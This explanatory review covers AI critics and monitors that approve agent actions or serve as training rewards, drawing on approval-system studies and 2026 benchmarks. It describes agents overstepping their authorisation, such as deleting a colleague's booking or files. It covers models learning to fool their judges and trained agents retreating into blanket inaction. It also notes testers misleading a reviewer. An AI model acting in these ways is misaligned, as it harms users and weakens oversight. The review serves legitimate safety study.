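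Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

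### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can edit certain folders and run local commands. It must request approval to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to give that approval in place of the user. The reviewer is another Codex agent that only reviews these requests, and it initially ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning.

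Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for separating the agent that acts from the reviewer that approves its actions. Training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Making that decision in a separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. The argument is plausible, especially given how agents behaved under pressure to meet a target in ODCV-Bench, but OpenAI didn't compare the reviewer with a main agent applying the same policy to its own requests.

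In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user, who would have been asked about all 720 actions without the reviewer.

In OpenAI's measurements, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that stayed inside it. These figures measure convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues chose the requests from those that users had already approved, but users approve nearly everything, so their approval doesn't show that an action was acceptable.

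On safety, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeagerness, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Anthropic's miss rate implies a lower figure, 83%, but it comes from real sessions. Developers who write a test case tend to know what is wrong with it, which can make the problem easier to see. The 90.3% is also within the uncertainty range of Anthropic's figure.

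The two companies withhold different information from their critics. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible updates to the user and the tool outputs, both of which Anthropic removes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does.

OpenAI does have other monitors read the agent's reasoning, because it can expose misbehaviour that the actions alone might not. SecurityBrief reports that one of them examines the tool use and internal reasoning of OpenAI's own coding agents within 30 minutes after a session ends, and sends suspicious cases to people. The difference in timing makes both choices sensible. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of bad intent after the session benefits from having more of it, while a reviewer that must approve or reject an action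 immediately is more likely to be misled by a persuasive excuse.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that auto-review guarantees nothing, that testers misled it, and that OpenAI doesn't offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Auto-review also judges only requests that need approval. If Ruth's office had set up its calendar tool to need no approval, the deletion of Anders's booking would never reach the reviewer.

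### When nobody has stated the rule

The companies measured their critics mostly on their own employees' work or on synthetic cases. When outside researchers tested the critics on vague requests, the results were much worse. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as cleaning up old files. Auto mode's classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. When file edits that auto mode allows without review are included, 81.0% of the out-of-bounds actions went through. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because the tasks are so different.

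In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. They configured Codex to review more of its commands than usual. The critics approved 54% of out-of-bounds actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the critics blocked out-of-bounds actions significantly more often than acceptable ones.

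In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting some that belong to a colleague. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but that limit wasn't in the request. Likewise, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so it's debatable whether these count as the critic's errors.

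Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, jobs or branches the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

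Claude Code's 67% and the earlier 54% are based on the same 24 actions. The critic missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three runs, so small differences between the products mean little. Stating the rule had a far larger effect than this variation between runs. However, the sentences stating the rule came from the answer key, and an office's own rules would be less complete.

Stating the rule helped the agents even more than it helped their critics. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the sentence added, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs, so the critics had nothing to catch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect on paired tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the request included an explicit statement of consent, but did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed it.

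Using a stronger model as the critic did not make up for leaving the rule unstated. When a better model from the same developer received the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all the second-stage requests. Because Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, its misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 without showing better judgment. On another set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

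In some of Codex's remaining misses, its reviewer recognised that consent was missing but decided this didn't matter much. In one run with the rule stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-bounds actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, typically recognises the danger but wrongly concludes that the user consented.

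That may be partly by design. OpenAI (2026) describes a reviewer that can approve an action either because the risk is low or because the user has sufficiently authorised it. This makes sense for preventing damage, but it isn't the same as enforcing a norm. For example, a cancelled booking would annoy Anders even though the harm is reversible, limited and small.

When the rules and the evidence are complete, some models judge consent very well. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation the same and changed only who had permitted it. A refund, for instance, is acceptable while the employee's authority to give refunds is active, but not after a manager revokes it. The study tested eight reviewers, none of which was a coding product's own critic, and two of them got all 160 cases right.

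A second reviewer made things worse in another part of that study, which used 1,215 requests from public access-control examples. The best single reviewer had wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. Adding a second critic does more harm than good when the first is nearly always right and the second rejects many legitimate requests.

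### Separate context, same developer

Auto mode and Auto-review are independent of the agent in context and role, but each company trained both the agent and its critic. The critic may also be the same model as the agent. When Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code's critic usually falls back on the agent's model, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max as both agent and critic.

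Neither company has published a comparison of its separate critic with self-critique, so the 17% doesn't show whether a separate critic does better, or by how much. Anthropic could have asked the agent, in the original conversation, whether the user had authorised each of the 52 overeager actions, and compared its answers with the classifier's.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It compares three arrangements inside Claude Code, all with the same agent, a small GLM model. In the first, the agent saw a summary of its file changes after each command and could undo them. The second was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier. In the third, the software ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, and a separate approver read a report of the effects before they became permanent.

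| Who judges, and on what evidence | Harm in 102 tasks with unexpected side effects | Harm in 682 broader tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, shown its own changes afterwards | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| Separate classifier, reading the command beforehand | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| Separate approver, shown the effects beforehand | 6.9% | 10.0% |

The tasks in the first column involve side effects that the command's text doesn't reveal. For example, a clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The agent did better than the separate classifier on these tasks because it could see what had happened. The classifier did better on the broader tasks. Some of that harm, such as a leaked password, can't be undone.

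In the first set, the agent reverted changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reverted nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Like the models that could repair errors but not find them, this agent mostly failed because it didn't notice a problem.

The separate approver had three advantages over the agent: it was a different model, it had a different job, and it judged before the effects were permanent. The table therefore can't show how much independence alone helped. Wu and colleagues also tested the same approver while changing only the information it was given. When it saw only the command, 44.1% of the tasks with side effects ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of matching harmless tasks. When it also saw a report of the command's effects, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked none of the harmless tasks. For Ruth's assistant, the equivalent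 report would be a preview of the cancellation notice, with Anders's name on it, before the calendar sends it.

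## What happens when the critic's verdict is used to train the agent?

A critic that blocks a command in Claude Code or Codex affects only that command. When developers use a critic's verdicts as a training reward, those verdicts, including the mistaken ones, shape everything the agent proposes afterwards. Ruth's assistant can look for another way to get the room if a critic wrongly blocks one booking, but it may learn not to book rooms at all if the critic makes the same mistake throughout training.

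### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest reward credits an agent for finishing its task and subtracts a penalty for each violation that the critic flags. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, writes the reward for an attempt $\tau$ as

$$r(\tau) = u(\tau) - \lambda\, v(\tau)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, $v$ is the number of flagged actions, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

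A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give the *advantage* of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

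Suppose Ruth's assistant makes four practice attempts to get her a room for two o'clock and loses 2 points for each flag. Each cell below gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Critic is right | Critic wrongly flags B | Critic misses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deletes Anders's booking and takes the room | −1 (−1.41) | −1 (−1) | 1 (+1) |
| B. Asks Anders, who agrees, then takes the room | 1 (+1.41) | −1 (−1) | 1 (+1) |
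| C. Reports that no room is free | 0 (0) | 0 (+1) | 0 (−1) |
| D. Books a room for three o'clock instead | 0 (0) | 0 (+1) | 0 (−1) |

A critic given only the calendar log might flag B because the log doesn't include Anders's reply. Training would then discourage asking him as strongly as taking his room, which pushes the assistant towards giving up. If the critic doesn't flag A, training encourages the deletion as strongly as the polite request.

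The penalty also has to be large enough. With a penalty of half a point per flag, deleting Anders's booking would get a higher reward than reporting that no room is free, so training would encourage the deletion even though the critic flagged it.

Making the penalty smaller doesn't protect the agent from false flags, either. Suppose all four attempts report that no room is free, and the critic wrongly flags one of them. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and $-\lambda$, and the advantages are +0.58 for the three unflagged attempts and −1.73 for the flagged one, for almost any value of $\lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks with $\lambda$, makes a small penalty affect training about as much as a large one. If the critic flags all four attempts, the penalties cancel. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result, that a judge adds nothing to the ranking when it gives every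 attempt in a group the same score.

### Models that grade themselves

Training on a model's verdicts goes back to *Constitutional AI*, in which a feedback model picked the less harmful of two responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model score its own responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), the model scores each response individually. Yuan and colleagues used the scores to form pairs of better and worse responses, trained the model to prefer the better ones, and had the improved model write and judge the next batch.

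Later versions often use a frozen copy of the model as the judge. This keeps the judge's standards the same throughout training, but the agent can still learn which mistakes the judge makes.

### A fixed rule against a self-critic

*RLVP* compares a self-critic with a fixed rule as sources of training reward. It uses norms that an agent can break and still finish its task, such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on task success solved the tasks but broke such norms in nearly every episode. When the researchers added a program that penalised each violation and rewarded each precondition the agent met, violations fell almost to zero and task success stayed high.

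The task reward and the credits were both important. When the researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems and penalised only its errors, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the *inaction trap*. Credits, in turn, can only reinforce something the agent actually tries. In one test, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did this by chance, so there was nothing to reward, but it learned to do it from a single scripted demonstration. Ruth's assistant likewise can't earn credit for asking Anders if it never asks him.

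The researchers also tried replacing the program with a critic that ran on the agent's own model. This critic caught violations evident on the surface. It caught hardly any that depended on earlier steps, even when the researchers gave it the rules, and larger critics did no better.

The self-critic did better on failures of intent, in which an airline's customer-service agent followed the procedural rules but didn't do what the customer wanted. Here the researchers compared it with fixed rules such as a ban on changing basic-economy tickets. They used F1, which is calculated from precision $P$ and recall $R$:

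$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The self-critic had an F1 score of 0.63, and the rules had an F1 score of 0.23. A critic that finds 70% of failures and is right 57% of the time when it flags one would score about 0.63. But F1 also depends on how common failures are. If half the cases were failures, a critic that flagged every case would score 0.67.

The self-critic failed as a training reward in both settings. On the airline tasks, the average reward for completing tasks rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with no critic and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the fixed rules, but fell from 0.01 to zero with the self-critic. The researchers also compared the rule and the critic on simpler customer-service tasks, using a 1.7-billion-parameter agent that initially failed every attempt. The table shows averages over three runs, late in training.

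| Source of the penalty | Precision | Recall | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Self-critic, updated with the agent | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Self-critic, frozen | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The critics caught every violation that the rule caught, and only 6% of their flags were wrong, yet training the agent on their verdicts did not help. Training with a frozen critic also failed, so the failure wasn't caused by the critic changing during training. The researchers attribute it to the incorrect flags.

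### How far to trust this result

The winning rule's results are much less reliable than they look. With three runs, a mean success of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47 are what you would get if one run always succeeded and the other two never did. Violations were just as uneven. To produce the reported figures, at least one run with the rule must have averaged close to 0.9 violations per episode, hardly better than the runs with the critics. *RLVP* nevertheless describes the rule as decisive on every seed, meaning in every run.

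The explanation for the critics' failure is also shaky. The researchers say the critics had a false-positive rate of about 6%, but the table gives their precision. A precision of 0.94 means that 6% of the flags were wrong. With perfect recall, the false-positive rate would then depend on how common violations are. It would be 6.4% if half the cases were violations, and 100% if 94% were, because the critic would be flagging every case.

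That second possibility is plausible because the agents trained on the critics still averaged about 0.94 violations per episode. If each critic judged whole episodes and flagged all of them, its recall would be perfect and its precision would be about 0.94. Every attempt in a group would then get the same penalty, the penalties would cancel, and the critic would have no effect on the agent. This is a guess, but it fits the published figures. A cleaner test of the researchers' explanation would be to add 6% of random wrong flags to the fixed rule and see whether training still works.

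The experiment also leaves open the main question of whether independent critique works better than self-critique. The critic was always the agent's own model, and the models were small, so there was no separate or stronger critic to compare it with.

### Training against another model's verdicts

The closest comparison uses mathematics problems rather than norms. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so it was right only 21% of the time. The model then judged its own answers without an answer key, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, so the self-judge's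 verdicts had caused it.

Zhou measures the damage as the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. If $a$ is the agent's accuracy, $m$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $f$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,m - a f \le 1 - a$$

An agent that is rarely wrong has few chances to fool its judge. When the model could reason normally, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

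In the format that suppressed reasoning, training against the self-judge led to a gap of 0.61 on a set of 128 problems. With a Llama model as the judge, the gap was about a third smaller, at 0.40. Zhou counts this among the failed defences because the judge still accepted far too much. But the reduction is the best evidence here that a critic from another model family makes a better reward than the agent itself. The Llama judge was stricter from the start, however, so its family may not be the reason.

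Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou tried a reward that required judges from three model families to agree. This panel accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards. A larger judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to make mistakes that look right to language models in general.

Changing the judge's procedure worked far better than changing the judge. Zhou told the judge to work out the problem for itself and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about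 380 wrong answers. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse when it committed to its own solution first.

An office could try this with norms by first asking the critic who has to agree before Anders's booking can go, then showing it what the assistant did. But Zhou's method needs an answer that a program can match exactly, and Ruth's request has several acceptable outcomes.

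Agents can exploit verdicts on norms in the same way. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break its company's policies. The model earned a reward for each violation found, and a language-model judge decided whether there was a violation for four of the 20 policies. When two people checked 208 of these cases, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge agreed with them only 39.6% of the time. None of its flags for changing a booking without explicit confirmation was right. During training with GRPO, those flags rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed check confirmed none of them. False flags increased this model's reward, whereas an agent penalized for violations would benefit when the judge missed them.

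### When a model's verdict makes a usable reward

Self-judgment does better in other comparisons. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against criteria written for that question. Averaged over four test sets, the trained model scored 44.6 with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, 44.7 with a larger Llama model, and 45.2 and 45.3 with two larger Qwen models. These differences are too small to show that any judge was better.

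The written criteria may explain why the self-judge did so well, since they specified what to look for. But a language model also graded the final answers, whereas Zhou used an answer key. If training had made the answers more convincing without making them better, the grader might have missed it. The same doubt applies to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which reports that trained models severely exploited judges that don't reason before giving a verdict. Models trained with judges that do reason kept improving, but another language model measured that improvement.

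A judge's accuracy may matter more than whose model it is. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a phone-operating agent using four judges that assessed whether it had completed its task.

| Judge used in training | Judge's accuracy | Agent's best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
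| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

Qwen and GPT-5.2 were equally accurate, but Qwen more often passed failed attempts, which directly rewards the wrong behaviour. The researchers treat the difference between the two as only suggestive, because it disappeared on the full set of tasks when they compared the agents at the end of training.

In *SeekJudge* (2026), however, computer-use agents trained with a model as the judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on test tasks than agents trained with the built-in rules. Both studies measured task success. A program that checks only the end result of a task may give no credit for partial progress, which a model can recognise.

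Wu and colleagues found that a self-critic can help in a limited role. They trained coding agents using a test suite to mark each attempt as passed or failed. The agent's own model was then shown a correct solution, and it compared failed attempts at the same task and picked the one that had made more progress. This could change an attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt could never outrank one that passed. With the longer training run, the 14-billion-parameter agent solved 34.7% of real software issues, compared with 32.1% when it trained on the tests alone. Random rewards of the same size didn't produce the gain. For norms, the equivalent would be to use a fixed rule to decide whether the assistant broke the booking policy, and a self-critic to rank only the attempts that followed it.

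### A checker compiled from written policy

Yu's experiment replaces the model's judgment with a program. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a test set in which an assistant handles banking, travel and office work, and its files and messages contain hostile text meant to redirect it. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each area, and a compiler turned each policy into rules. One rule forbids payments to a recipient whom the user never named and who doesn't appear in the account's history. The rules are norms about authority, although their purpose here is security.

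The training works as follows:

1. The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempts each training task several times.
2. The checker replays every attempt and marks each call that it would have refused.
3. The agent trains on its own successful attempts that contain no marked call.
4. Yu pairs these with attempts at the same task that do contain one, cut off just after the forbidden call.
5. The agent trains to prefer the compliant attempt in each pair.

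Yu's method uses the two parts of the reward formula to sort attempts, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. The method used only 113 pairs. On tasks held out from training, the share of trajectories with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, averaged over three runs. The rate of successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before.

To find out whether the checker's verdicts were responsible, Yu kept the compliant attempts and changed how the rejected ones were chosen.

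| Rejected attempts | Trajectories with a violation |
|---|---|
| None (step 3 only) | 28.8% |
| Failed attempts without a violation | 31.9% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% |
| Any failed attempts | 20.2% |
| Attempts with a call the checker would refuse | 10.3% |

The agent learned from seeing which attempts broke the policy, and this training partly carried over to new rules. An agent trained only on banking and travel cut its violations in office work from 34.8% to 16.7%. The reduction came mostly with tools that the office tasks shared with travel.

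Some of the improvement came from the agent avoiding risky tools altogether. On the banking tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. On the travel tasks, the agent stopped creating calendar events, and its overall success there fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in the run that Yu reports by area. In a separate test on airline customer service, where Yu used hand-written rules, the trained agent committed no violations but also made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations, which is another example of the inaction trap. It still succeeded in 31.7% of the conversations, presumably because those customers needed no change.

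The checker that selected the training pairs also counted the violations afterwards, so the 10.3% leaves out any violations the checker can't detect. The fall in successful attacks is better evidence, because the benchmark measures it separately. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) shows why a separate final check is useful, though it studies self-improving driving and robot systems, not norms. In its driving experiments, a system that relied on its own critic kept a worse version of itself in every run. A judge that had no part in training rejected all 15 proposed updates.

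Yu didn't compare the checker with a language-model critic, whether the agent's own or a separate one. The study shows that verdicts from a written policy can train an agent, but it doesn't show that a model reading the same policy would have done worse.

### What a fixed checker can't express

A checker of this kind can use only the information it receives. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines one as a function

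$$g(\text{tool name, arguments, database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow, reject}\}$$

that makes no calls to a language model. If Anders gave up the room during a chat in the corridor, the function has no way to tell.

Simple rules also fail on ordinary language. Before the agent could add to a calendar, Yu's checker required the user's messages to contain one of twelve request words, such as "schedule" or "change". One user wrote "add an event", which has none of those words, so the checker blocked the request. It also blocked a bill payment because the account number was in the bill and not in the user's message. Of the 71 successful training attempts that the checker marked as violations, 26 were marked because of mistakes like these, and the agent was never trained on those attempts as good examples.

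A checker can also allow actions it should refuse. One rule was meant to ensure that the user had asked for a particular calendar event, but it checked only that the user had asked for some change, so an event planted by an attacker could pass. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's attempts through the checker before any training to find legitimate actions that it refuses. This doesn't find gaps like the one that lets planted events pass.

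A capable model is not enough to write better rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the compiler behind these checkers, in which a language model drafts rules from a policy and a program tests whether they could work. The program had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools that log the user in.

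Rules about tool calls can't capture some norms. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say, such as a ban on lying to coworkers. Intent is just as hard to capture. On the airline tasks in *RLVP*, fixed rules could forbid changes that are never allowed, but they couldn't identify which of the allowed changes the customer wanted. To do that, a rule would have to include the customer's request. The compiler also can't produce a rule from a norm that nobody has written down.
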